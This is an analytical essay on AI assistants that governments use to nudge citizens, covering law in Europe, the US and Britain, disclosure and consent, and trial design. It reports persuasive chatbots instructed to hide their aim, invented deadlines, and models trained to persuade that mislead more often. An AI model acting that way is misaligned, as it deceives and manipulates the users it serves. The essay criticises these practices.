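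The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of high-risk systems, such as one that recommends to an official whether someone should receive unemployment benefit and one that invites people to a medical screening after checking whether they are eligible. It also gives an example that is not high-risk, a system that uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support services, and suggests and pre-fills their applications.

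By this reasoning, an assistant that mentions a top-up to anyone who describes a low income would probably avoid the heavier duties, while one that checks the pensioner's records and replies "You qualify" might not. The second answer is more useful, and a mistake in it would do more harm. But the classification doesn't depend on how hard the assistant pushes, so one that never judged eligibility could argue with the pensioner for twenty minutes without becoming high-risk under this category.

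These duties do not apply yet. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved them to 2 December 2027. The regulation's recitals attribute the change to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Systems that public authorities already use by the new date may have until 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

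### The United States: propaganda and procurement

The United States has no general federal law on nudging. In 2015 President Obama signed an order that encouraged agencies to use behavioural science to improve their programmes. The oldest relevant limit is in the government's annual funding laws, which for decades have barred agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised.

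Congress has never defined the phrase "publicity or propaganda." The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, applies it to material that glorifies an agency or its officials, purely partisan material, and covert propaganda, which hides that the government is its source.

In the best-known recent case, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used Thunderclap, a service that posted one message to many people's social media accounts at once, to promote a new rule in 2014 on which waters federal law protects. About 980 supporters signed up, and the message could reach an estimated 1.8 million people. The message, which the EPA had written, read like a personal statement of support for the agency's efforts on clean water. In December 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that this was covert propaganda, because people who saw the post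 on a friend's account could not tell that it came from the government. The GAO also found that the EPA had broken a separate ban on indirect lobbying by linking to outside pages that urged readers to contact Congress. The EPA disagreed with both findings.

The supporters knew who had written the message, so the violation was hiding the source from their followers. A state assistant on an official website does not hide its source, because users know whose site they are on. America.gov could therefore promote a federal savings account in every second reply without producing covert propaganda. The rule would matter more if an agency secretly paid a private company to have its popular chatbot recommend a government programme.

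One-sided content is usually allowed if the source is clear. In 2004 the GAO examined a flyer and advertisements about changes to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and found notable omissions but no violation. Later that year it found covert propaganda in the same campaign, because the government had produced video segments that looked like independent television news.

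A newer rule, memorandum M-25-21, deals with AI directly. The White House budget office issued it in April 2025 to set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. As in Europe, the safeguards apply more to decisions about people than to influence on people's own decisions.

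A second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, comes closer. It implements a presidential order requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This bans one type of hidden steering, but it targets the companies that supply models. It is unclear whether the rule would stop an agency from adding a slant through its own system prompt, and it has little bearing on a nudge towards paying tax early.

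The Privacy Act of 1974 adds some protection. An agency that asks people for information to keep in their records must tell them the main purpose it will use the information for. A stated purpose such as "to help you find services" would probably satisfy that duty even if the agency also used the answers to choose the most persuasive wording.

### Britain: data rights, a public register and propriety

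British data-protection law, amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, requires public bodies to process personal data fairly and to tell people why they are using it. People can object when an agency uses their data for a public task, and the agency must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A pensioner could use this right against an assistant that chose its arguments based on old conversations, but only if they knew it was doing so.

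The 2025 Act made it easier for organisations to automate significant decisions about people, provided that they tell the person and offer human review and a chance to contest the result. Refusing a claim for Pension Credit counts as a significant decision, but putting Pension Credit at the bottom of an AI assistant's reply almost certainly does not, even though the pensioner may lose the same £40 a week.

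Marketing rules give people limited protection against government nudges. People have an absolute right to stop direct marketing, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, does not treat a message as direct marketing if a public body needs to send it to carry out its functions. A reminder about an unclaimed benefit would therefore normally fall outside the rules.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing the algorithms that public bodies use. Central government departments must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts with the public directly, as chatbots do. A record covers the tool's purpose, how it works, what data it uses and what risks it poses. The requirement is government policy, not statute, so there is no fine for ignoring it. A record could reveal that engineers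 had tuned an assistant to increase claims, but only if the agency treated this as part of the tool's purpose, and few users would read the record before using the assistant.

The Government Communication Service, the professional body for official communicators, has propriety rules that bear more directly on content. Official communication must be relevant to the government's responsibilities, objective and explanatory, and good value for money, and it must not be party political. These rules would exclude an assistant that praised ministers, and they count against one-sided argument. But the government has long run campaigns against smoking and drink-driving under them, so they clearly allow it to try to change behaviour.

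How this applies to GOV.UK Chat is unsettled. The closest thing to a public commitment is the Government Digital Service's statement that the assistant does not attempt to provide advice. That statement does not rule out promotion, since an assistant can invite people to join the organ donor register without advising anyone.

Nudge units also have guidance from the OECD, whose 2022 *Good Practice Principles for Ethical Behavioural Science in Public Policy* takes officials through the ethical questions that arise at each stage of a project. The principles are soft law, so governments can adopt them and critics can hold governments to them, but citizens can't enforce them. They also predate the spread of AI assistants.

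### Should a company's terms limit a government?

An agency that builds its assistant on a commercial model usually agrees to the maker's usage rules, and some of these are stricter than the law. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities, or conduct political campaigning or lobbying. Google, whose Gemini models help run America.gov, bars misleading claims about government processes when the claims are intended to deceive.

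Anthropic, which is helping to build the British employment pilot, also tries to train limits into its Claude models. Its January 2026 constitution, which describes how the models should behave, lets organisations that deploy Claude restrict and adapt it but not make it work against its users. Claude is not supposed to tell even white lies, and the document lists false urgency as an example of manipulation. The invented Friday deadline would therefore break Anthropic's rules, though Article 5 would probably allow it.

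There is a good case for such terms. A company shouldn't have to help deceive the public just because its customer is a government. Its rules can also take effect years before a legislature acts. The European Commission already expects providers to exclude prohibited practices in their terms of use.

But private terms are a poor basis for citizens' rights. The pensioner is not a party to the contract, so she can't enforce it. The company can rewrite its policy or grant exceptions, as Anthropic did for some government agencies in 2024. It may also be reluctant to accuse a large customer of breaking the terms. An agency that dislikes the terms can switch to another supplier or run an open model itself. There is also a democratic objection, because voters can remove a government but have no say in what a technology company considers manipulative.

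A dispute in February 2026 showed how fragile these limits are. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Few governments would drop a supplier over the wording of a benefits reminder, but a supplier that wants to keep its contracts may not object to the wording. Vendors' rules are useful as a second safeguard if a public rule sets the same limits and citizens can enforce it.

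### The steering that remains legal

Suppose an employment agency in an EU country tunes its assistant to get people off benefits quickly. The assistant starts by saying it is an AI system run by the agency. When a jobseeker asks about options, it lists a warehouse job first and a six-month training course third. It describes both accurately, both are reasonable options, and the jobseeker can choose either. The assistant never mentions the agency's aim.

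Article 5 almost certainly doesn't apply, because nobody suffers significant harm and the order of a list hardly impairs anyone's judgement. The agency has met its duty under Article 50. Data-protection law requires it to state why it uses the jobseeker's data, but "to support your search for work" would probably be specific enough. An American agency could do the same without breaking the ban on covert propaganda.

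The assistant still does not meet the Commission's description of lawful persuasion, which includes explaining the system's objectives. But that does not automatically make its influence illegal. Many of the mild nudges a state assistant could make would fall between lawful persuasion as the Commission describes it and the manipulation that the Act bans.

If the jobseeker asks the assistant whether it is an AI, it must answer truthfully under the European Commission's transparency guidelines. Article 50 does not require it to disclose what the agency tuned it to achieve, even if the jobseeker asks.

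## What should citizens be told, and what should they be asked to agree to?

An agency can disclose four things when its assistant steers someone. European law requires it to disclose only that the person is talking to an AI system. Suppose the pensioner has asked about the heating bill and the assistant is about to mention Pension Credit.

| What the agency discloses | Possible wording |
|---|---|
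| The speaker is an AI | "I'm an AI system, not a member of staff." |
| It is trying to influence a choice | "I'm going to encourage you to claim Pension Credit." |
| Whose goal this serves, and why | "The pensions department wants more people who qualify to claim, because many miss out." |
| Which personal data shaped the message | "I'm raising it because you said you live alone on the State Pension." |

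All four together take about fifty words. Officials may still hesitate for fear that a nudge stops working once people know about it. Bovens wrote that such techniques "typically work best in the dark".

### Do nudges survive disclosure?

In the best-known test, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015, *Warning*) asked volunteers to fill in hypothetical forms saying what medical treatment they would want near death. The researchers had already ticked the answers that put comfort first on some forms and the answers that prolonged life on others.

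Among people who learned about the ticked answers only afterwards, 46.9% chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% when it was not, a gap of 17 percentage points. The gap was 10 points among people who knew beforehand, so the warning seems to have weakened the default's effect without removing it. When the people who learned afterwards filled in a blank form, an 11-point gap remained, so the original ticks had a lasting influence on what they wanted or thought they wanted.

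This warning told participants about the nudge but gave no purpose for it, because there wasn't one. Participants knew that the researchers had given other people the opposite default. A government default usually has a goal, and people who are told the goal might see the default as good advice or become suspicious of it.

A laboratory experiment published in 2018 by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues disclosed the purpose of a default and used real money. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, singles it out for its comparatively high stakes. Students in Rotterdam and Hamburg received €10 and could give some of it to climate protection. Those who saw no default gave €1.82 on average, and those who saw a default button suggesting €8 gave €2.95. Other groups saw the same default and were also told that it might influence them, that its purpose was to encourage larger gifts, or both. Average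 gifts in these groups ranged from €2.85 to €3.04, so disclosure made no visible difference. But each of the two groups told the purpose had only about 40 students, so the experiment could easily have missed it if disclosure had halved the default's effect.

Reviews of the wider literature have found similar results. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Announced nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. That advantage disappeared among studies with a no-nudge control group, and corrections for publication bias gave estimates from just below zero to 0.40. A second review, summarised on a University of Pennsylvania website, covered 87 tests and found that disclosure helped in 38% of cases and made no difference in 60%. Explaining how the nudge works was the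 only kind of disclosure that seemed to strengthen it.

Disclosure does sometimes weaken a nudge. Michaelsen describes an experiment in which disclosing a default cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. In another, a message about what most people choose had less effect when the researchers disclosed the nudge, though that nudge steered people towards a risky lottery. People may resist a disclosed nudge more when they doubt that it is good for them.

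The evidence that openness is harmless is also narrow. Defaults account for 88% of the effects that Bruns and colleagues pooled, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey. The nudges usually benefited the researchers, for example by getting people to answer extra questions unpaid. Some disclosures asked participants to help the research, and people who depend on researchers for payment may have read that as an instruction.

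Many participants also failed to take in the disclosure. In several studies that Michaelsen reviewed, about half or fewer could identify the notice's content from a few options. This can hide a real effect of disclosure. If a notice halves a nudge's influence on those who understand it, and only half do, the nudge's average influence falls by just a quarter, which a small study will probably miss.

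### AI labels and warnings of persuasion

AI-written arguments raise a different problem, because most people already know or guess that the author is a machine. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another that a human policy expert did, and a third saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with an interval of about two points either way.

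A label might matter more in a live conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this with 1,500 British adults in the last week of July, just before the European duty to disclose AI took effect. Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because earlier research had found that people could be persuaded on them. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's AI label, then a banner throughout the chat. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its aim.

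Opinions moved 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label, and only 6.3 when the instructions were shown. Nearly everyone remembered the label, but it did not reduce the shift because 98% or 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew that they had talked with an AI.

The halving probably overstates what an honest agency would lose. The card revealed that somebody had ordered the chatbot to conceal its purpose, which alone may have put readers on guard. An agency that discloses its aim wouldn't need to give that order. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed intent, method and concealment together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

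A warning of intent can also fail. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the warning and the "Sponsored" labels made no reliable difference. When later asked which books the system had favoured, people who had seen both scored only 35% for accuracy. A reader picking a novel may not care who paid for the recommendation, or may not connect the label with the chatbot's praise. The British card made that connection explicit by quoting the instructions.

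| Influence tested | What the researchers disclosed | Effect without disclosure | Effect with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on a treatment form | That a default was present | 17 pp | 10 pp |
| Suggested €8 climate gift | Possible influence, purpose, or both | +€1.13 | +€1.03 to +€1.22 |
| Written policy message | AI author | About 10 points | No clear change |
| Conversation about a policy | AI speaker | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
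| Conversation about a policy | AI speaker, intent and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Chatbot promoting books | Intent, and which books | 61.2% chose one | 55.5%, not a reliable drop |

People in these experiments were not told which personal data had shaped a message, so the effect of the fourth line in the pensioner's example is unknown.

Secrecy may help a persuader less than these figures suggest. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly promoted a universal basic income to some of them, which moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade, because people seldom raise such a subject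 while asking for something else. A state assistant has far more, since its users bring up benefits, tax and work themselves. An agency therefore can't take this result as proof that covert steering would be harmless.

Where disclosure does weaken influence, some people may lose out. If a sentence of disclosure cut a gain of 1.4 percentage points to 0.7, seven fewer pensioners in every thousand would claim. That is a real loss, but an agency that hides its purpose to avoid it has decided that people should act on a false belief about who is advising them, and it would have to defend that decision if they found out.

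### What people say they accept

Bruns and colleagues note that majorities in Europe and the United States support nudges in surveys and prefer open ones to hidden ones. The preference for openness is hard to interpret because, as Michaelsen points out, most surveys compare different policies, such as telling employees about a medical plan and enrolling them in it by default. Respondents who favour telling employees may value openness or may just dislike automatic enrolment.

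People view AI persuasion less favourably. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with on an issue they cared about was contacting them, through either a person or a chatbot, to either inform or persuade them. On a seven-point scale, persuasive intent and the use of a chatbot each lowered acceptability by 0.5 to 0.6 points in both countries. Persuasive intent also raised people's sense that their freedom was under threat by 0.8 to 0.9 points, while the use of a chatbot raised it by only 0.2 to 0.3. Both made people think worse of the organisation behind the campaign.

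These were opposing political campaigns, and people should be more receptive to an offer of help with a heating bill. The OECD reports that the Behavioural Insights Team found most people in favour of government using AI to help citizens, and that support rose among those who had tried such tools. But Hale (2026) reports in *Citizens want the benefits of AI* that people also want to know more about how governments use AI. Support for an assistant that helps people is not evidence of support for one that also steers their choices, so an agency planning to do both should ask the public about both.

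People's trust seems to depend on when they are told about a nudge. In some of the experiments that Michaelsen reviewed, people thought worse of whoever had set a default if they learned about it afterwards, but not if they were told beforehand. But in the British chatbot experiment, people who had seen the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stiffer penalties for it. That campaign had instructions it would want to hide, though, and an agency whose instructions would anger people has a reason to change them.

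A notice that people overlook may give little protection. When Salvi's team revealed which books were sponsored, people who had already seen the warning and the labels gave up their books about as often as other users of the persuasive chatbots.

### Where to put the information

The most direct place to disclose a nudge is in the chat, just before it happens, with a line such as "The department wants more people to claim this, so I'm going to suggest it." The person being nudged then sees the disclosure when it is relevant. But people stop noticing a line they have seen many times, and every extra sentence pushes useful content down the screen.

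Even a plain AI label may have side effects. The Debrief reports research in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. That would be a problem for an assistant whose answers are mostly right. However, Gallegos and colleagues found no change in how accurate people thought their messages were, so the effect may depend on the setting.

A "Why am I seeing this?" button keeps the chat short and leaves room for detail about personal data, though few people will press it. The explanation could show that the suggestion came from the pensioner's remark about living alone, and that the system had not used health records. A language model asked to explain its own reply can give a plausible reason that isn't the real one, so the agency would need to build the answer from a log of the instructions and data the system received. The agency should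 also consider who else may see the explanation, since one that repeats a debt or a diagnosis could expose someone using a library computer or someone whose partner checks their phone.

A public register of active nudges would help people whose job is to scrutinise government. Each entry could give the nudge's aim, the exact instruction, the official who approved it, the groups it affects, its start and end dates and the expected gain. Few pensioners would read it, but a charity for older people might, and could complain on their behalf. Britain's existing register of algorithms has one entry per tool, which is not detailed enough to show that an agency changed a sentence in March to increase benefit claims.

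A register of nudges needs a rule about what to include, since the order in which options are listed always has some influence. A workable rule would cover any wording, ranking, reminder or default that officials chose or kept because of its effect on what users do. Staff would have to keep the register current, and an agency could bury an important entry among hundreds of trivial ones.

Publishing the system prompt with a dated log of changes is the most exact form of disclosure. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps, and xAI published Grok's in 2025. Citizens could have used a log for America.gov to check whether somebody changed its instructions on the day it stopped answering questions about the 2020 election.

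Publishing an assistant's prompt makes it easier for people to trick the system into breaking its rules, so an agency may need to withhold a few security instructions and say that it has done so. The prompt can also look neutral while other parts of the system steer citizens, for example if engineers rank Pension Credit below fuel discounts in the search step or train the model on conversations that ended in a claim. A public log of the assistant's instructions would therefore have to cover ranking weights and training targets as well.

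All these forms depend on the agency telling the truth. An official could register a nudge as "helping people find suitable work" when the real aim is to reduce the number of people on benefits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the stated purpose with the measure engineers used to choose between versions, which is harder to misrepresent.

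### Four kinds of consent

Telling people about influence doesn't mean that they have agreed to it. A jobseeker who opens a state assistant and clicks "Continue" has agreed to use the service. Agencies may be tempted to read that click as agreement to three further things:

- **Personalised influence:** the assistant may choose its suggestions, reminders or arguments to suit this person.
- **Use of sensitive data:** it may draw on health, disability, debt or family circumstances to do so.
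- **Being in an experiment:** the agency may give this person a version chosen by chance and record what happens.

Someone could reasonably accept a weekly reminder but refuse to let the system use their record of depression to word it. Another person might accept both but not want researchers to read the conversation. If one consent button covers everything, people who need the service will press it, and the agency won't learn which of these uses they accept.

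Separate buttons don't remove the agency's power over the jobseeker. Someone whose rent may depend on the agency's decision may agree because refusing could look uncooperative, even if no official would hold it against them. European and British data-protection law recognises this problem in the recitals to the General Data Protection Regulation, which warn that consent given to a public authority is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides. Agencies therefore usually rely on their public duties as the legal basis for using personal data. Consent to steering would then be an extra protection for the person, and it shouldn't let the agency do anything it otherwise couldn't.

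Consent is closer to voluntary if people lose nothing by refusing. A jobseeker who refused would have to get the same payment, just as quickly, with equally good help, and the staff who judge the claim should not be able to see whether the jobseeker agreed. An agency that has closed its offices and phone lines can't offer this to someone who objects to using the assistant at all.

The way an agency asks for consent also affects whether people give it, so the request can itself be a nudge. Suppose that for every 100 eligible pensioners who receive personalised follow-up, 5 more make a claim. If follow-up is off by default and 20% switch it on, 1,000 eligible pensioners will make 10 extra claims. If the agency switches it on for everyone and 90% keep it on, they will make 45.

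Opt-in respects people who would rather be left alone, but it tends to miss people too tired, ill or confused to change a setting, and they may need the follow-up most. Opt-out reaches them by taking silence as agreement. European law rightly does not count a pre-ticked box as consent, since people can leave a box ticked without meaning to agree. Opt-out is easier to defend for a mild nudge, such as one reminder about a half-finished form, than for an assistant that remembers private remarks and uses them in its arguments.

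A third approach is to ask people what they want help with. A jobseeker might choose "keep me to my plan of two applications a week", and a pensioner might choose "tell me about any money I could be missing". The agency can then judge each nudge against a goal the person has stated. This seems better than asking for a general yes or no, because people know more about their own aims than about what "personalised support" means in a privacy notice.

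Letting people choose their goals from a menu still leaves the agency some control. If the menu offers "find a job quickly" but not "find a job that uses my training", officials have steered people before the conversation starts, so there should be a box for goals in the person's own words. People also can't ask about a benefit they have never heard of. An assistant could mention a relevant benefit once without prior agreement, as a decent adviser would, and keep reminders and persuasion for people who have asked for them.

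### The jobseekers' personality test

In 2013, British jobcentres neglected both honesty and consent when they sent some unemployed people to an online questionnaire called "My Strengths", which the Behavioural Insights Team had helped to introduce. It asked them to rate 48 statements about themselves and then listed their greatest strengths. A blogger found that the results were meaningless. In April, the Guardian reported that people who gave quite different answers, or skipped the questions, could get the same list of strengths.

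The Guardian also reported that at least one jobseeker had received a warning that they could lose their benefits if they did not complete the exercise. The American institute behind the original questionnaire said that the short version had failed its scientific validation and that the institute had told the team to stop using it.

The aim was benign. The department defended the exercise as a way to build people's confidence by getting them to think about what they are good at, and it may well do that. But jobseekers believed that the results described them, and any encouragement they took from the results depended on that belief. Disclosing the purpose could not have fixed this unless the department also admitted that the results were meaningless. Jobseekers also had no real choice about taking part, because their benefits were under threat.

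An honest version would have been easy to write: "This optional exercise asks you to think about your strengths. It isn't a scientific test." It might have worked less well on some people, but it would not have left claimants wondering whether the jobcentre had made up other things too.

An AI assistant could repeat this mistake in a way that is much harder to detect. The blogger exposed the questionnaire by showing that different answers led to identical results. A language model could write each jobseeker a different, flattering and equally baseless profile, full of details from their work history, so two jobseekers who compared profiles would find nothing suspicious.

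### Experiments without individual consent

Nudge units rarely ask permission before they test a letter, and there is a reasonable case for this. The agency may lawfully send either version to everyone, so nobody gets worse treatment than it could have given them without a trial. A change of wording usually carries little risk. Asking tens of thousands of people first would cost more than many trials do, and those who replied would differ from those who didn't. Sending everyone an untested letter is hardly more respectful, since untested messages can do harm, as the Texas road signs showed.

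American research rules reflect much of this reasoning. The Common Rule, the federal policy that protects people who take part in research, normally requires an ethics committee to review a study and researchers to get informed consent. It exempts studies that a federal agency runs or supports to evaluate or improve public benefit or service programmes, including the procedures for obtaining benefits. The agency must list each such project on a public federal website before the research on people starts, but it doesn't have to tell those people.

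A federal trial of how an assistant explains a benefit would probably qualify for the exemption. A trial comparing versions with and without guilt might qualify too, because the exemption depends on the study's subject and who runs it, not on how intrusive it is. Another exemption in the same rule, for brief and harmless behavioural studies, applies only if adults agree beforehand to take part, and researchers may deceive them only if they have agreed to that too. An agency may therefore be able to test a conversation about someone's disability payments without asking them, even though a university relying on the second exemption to test a puzzle game has to ask its players.

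The case for testing letters without consent also applies to some changes in an assistant, such as testing which of two accurate opening sentences leads more people to the right form. For these tests, it would be enough to tell people clearly that the service tries out different wordings and give them a way to decline.

The case for testing without consent is weaker when the test involves open-ended persuasion. Officials can read both versions of a letter before a trial and confirm that each is acceptable, but they can't read in advance what a model will write to a frightened person several messages into a conversation. People also reveal personal information as they talk. A pensioner who mentions a bereavement to explain an unpaid bill has not agreed to its use in a study of which appeals work best on bereaved people. Researchers may have to read the conversation to measure the result, whereas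 in a letter trial they can usually count claims in records the agency already holds.

Cost is also no longer much of a reason to skip consent, because an assistant can ask permission in one sentence at almost no expense. The agency can then randomly assign a version to each person who agrees. The comparison between versions will still be fair, though the result may not apply to people who refused. Agencies should ask for individual consent whenever a test varies emotional pressure, uses what people have confided, or keeps prompting them after they have said no. Anyone who declines should get the ordinary assistant, with no second request and no loss of service.

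## How should AI-delivered nudges be tested before and after launch?

An agency that wants its assistant to encourage benefit claims should compare it, in a randomised trial, with a neutral assistant and with the best letter it already sends. It should count how many people in each group are receiving the benefit several months later. It also has to keep checking after launch, because engineers can change the assistant's model and instructions at any time. Published tests of government assistants have mostly measured how accurate the answers are and how much users like them.

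### What GOV.UK Chat's pilots measured

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots. In the first, 10,136 people used a web version to ask 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app.

Staff measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and trust. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. All 508 attempts by users to trick the system into giving inappropriate replies failed. In a survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. Those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses the team analysed. If they come from those responses, the true share of users who found it useful could be between about 59% and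 84%.

The pilots did not measure effects on behaviour. The closest measures were 99 usability tests, in which people attempted five timed tasks, and an analysis of 4,764 user journeys. Participants said the answers helped them decide what to do next, but the team doesn't report checking whether they did it. These measures were reasonable for a service meant to provide information, but they can't show whether someone who asked about Pension Credit went on to claim it, or whether different wording would have mattered.

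New Zealand's Govt.nz also relied on users' own accounts in its pilot, where 85% of participants said the assistant was more efficient than their previous ways of finding government information. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues that asked people what they did after 20-minute conversations with an AI, and people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. A benefits agency can check its own records of who claimed, which are better evidence than a survey.

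The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises evaluators to consider an experiment first. They can randomise who gets access to a system, when they get it, or who receives encouragement to use it. But the guidance's worked example of a government chatbot includes no trial of its effect on users. The hypothetical evaluators compare user satisfaction and help-centre calls before and after the launch, then try to separate the chatbot's contribution from that of a website overhaul two months earlier. An agency that copied this example could find that people liked a persuasive assistant without learning whether it had changed their decisions.

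### A trial for Pension Credit

Suppose the pensions department has a list of households that seem to qualify for Pension Credit but have never claimed. It divides them at random into three groups.

| Group | What the household gets |
|---|---|
| Letter | The best existing letter, with a phone number and web page |
| Neutral assistant | The same letter, plus a link to an assistant that explains Pension Credit and answers questions |
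| Encouraging assistant | The same letter and link, but the system prompt also tells the assistant to encourage eligible people to claim |

Comparing the first two groups shows what a conversation adds to a letter, and comparing the last two shows what the nudge adds to the conversation. Without the neutral assistant, the department might credit the nudge with claims that people made because the assistant had explained the savings rules. It also needs the letter group, or it could report a success that a letter would have matched, a mistake the HPV vaccine trial avoided.

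The department randomises households rather than individuals because couples claim together and may share a phone. Each link contains a code, so a household gets the same version every time it returns. All three groups get the same number of reminders on the same days. The two assistants use the same model, search system and reply length, so only the instruction differs. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes an earlier online trial that varied how easily people could reach a language model and, in one group, the instructions the model received.

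Before sending any letters, the department publishes a plan that names the main outcome, the comparisons, the sample size and the conditions for stopping early. The main outcome should be the share of households receiving Pension Credit after six months, taken from payment records. Clicks and other early counts would be available sooner, but they can mislead. The tax app's adaptive messages, for example, got people to file earlier without getting more of them to file.

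The department should count awards instead of applications, because an assistant can easily raise applications by encouraging people who don't qualify. It should also count refusals and, after a year, overpayments that claimants have to repay. The analysis should include every household, even those that never open the link or give up after the first reply.

Evaluators could survey a random sample from each group at six months about stress, money worries and trust in the department. The survey could reveal widespread distress, but it would not detect the benefit of the extra money. If 14 more households in every thousand claim, and each gains a full point on a ten-point wellbeing scale, the group's average rises by only 0.014 points. With a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 2), detecting that rise would take about 320,000 completed surveys in each group.

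### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the share who would claim under each version, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 17.2% to 18.6%, each group needs 7.85 × (0.1424 + 0.1514) ÷ 0.014², or about 11,800 households. Three groups need about 35,400, and most other questions the department might want to answer require larger samples.

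| What the department wants to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 17.2% to 18.6% | 11,800 |
| The same rise, with a stricter threshold because there are three comparisons | 15,700 |
| The same rise within a subgroup that is a fifth of the sample | 59,000 |
| A 1.4-point difference in effect between two halves of the sample | 47,000 |
| A 1.4-point gain among users, if half of households open the assistant | 46,400 |
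| The same gain, if one in ten opens it | 1.14 million |
| A harm that doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |

Low engagement is the biggest problem. If only one household in ten opens the assistant, a gain of 1.4 points among users becomes 0.14 points across the group, and detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people. The department can avoid much of this increase when it compares the two assistants. Households can't tell which version they have until they open the link, so the department can leave out those that never open it. It would then need to invite about 118,000 households per version to get 11,800 users of each. It can't compare either assistant with the letter this way, because households that open a link differ from those that don't.

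An average gain can hide a loss among people who are very old, disabled or less fluent in English. In its guidance, the UK government suggests recruiting extra people from small but important groups, then adjusting the overall result to allow for this.

Even a large trial may miss rare harms. If none of the 11,800 households that get the encouraging version suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,900, or about 250 households per million. The department therefore has to keep looking for harm after launch.

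GOV.UK Chat's two pilots together had fewer than half the users needed to compare two versions, even if every user had been an eligible pensioner. In its *Randomization Code Review*, the American Office of Evaluation Sciences requires enough statistical power to detect a meaningful effect before any trial begins. Under that rule, an agency with too few users would have to run its trial longer or find partners.

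### What a letter trial doesn't have to deal with

Because an assistant's replies vary, staff should ask it the same few hundred questions many times before launch, including questions from people who are confused or grieving, or who have already said no. During the trial, auditors should read a random sample of real conversations, without knowing which version produced them, and mark false statements, missing options, and pressure.

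The agency needs these audits as well as a count of claims, because the use of manipulative tactics was a poor predictor of persuasiveness in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. A count of claims could miss a guilt trip that fails to persuade anyone, which is still wrong.

The risk of misleading tactics grows if engineers tune the assistant to get more people to claim benefits. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The trained models usually misled more often, even when instructed to stay truthful. For one model, the share of sales pitches with a misrepresentation rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, and the share of election messages with disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. That model's social media posts became more accurate, but the other model's became much less accurate. Because the audiences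 were simulated and another AI model judged most of the results, the experiment can't predict how often a benefits assistant would mislead people. It does suggest that rewarding a model for success can make it mislead more often, even if nobody intends that.

An audit of 200 conversations would almost certainly miss a rise from 5.1% to 6.4%. Detecting it takes about 5,000 conversations per version, too many for staff to read. An AI checker could compare every factual statement with official guidance, while people review a random sample to see how often the checker is wrong. The agency should reject any version that fails on accuracy or pressure before anyone looks at how many claims it produced, because a large gain would tempt officials to excuse a few false deadlines.

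Updating an assistant can make its trial results out of date. The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat so that engineers can replace its model as better ones appear, and Govt.nz reports that rewriting the prompt improved its assistant's performance by 77% to 115% in early tests. If a new prompt can affect quality that much, it could also change how strongly the assistant nudges people. Each trial report should therefore name the model and include the prompt, and the amount of retesting should depend on what has changed.

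| Change | Suggested retest |
|---|---|
| A corrected fact or a repaired link | Automated test questions |
| New wording for the encouragement | Test questions, a conversation audit and a random half of users on each wording |
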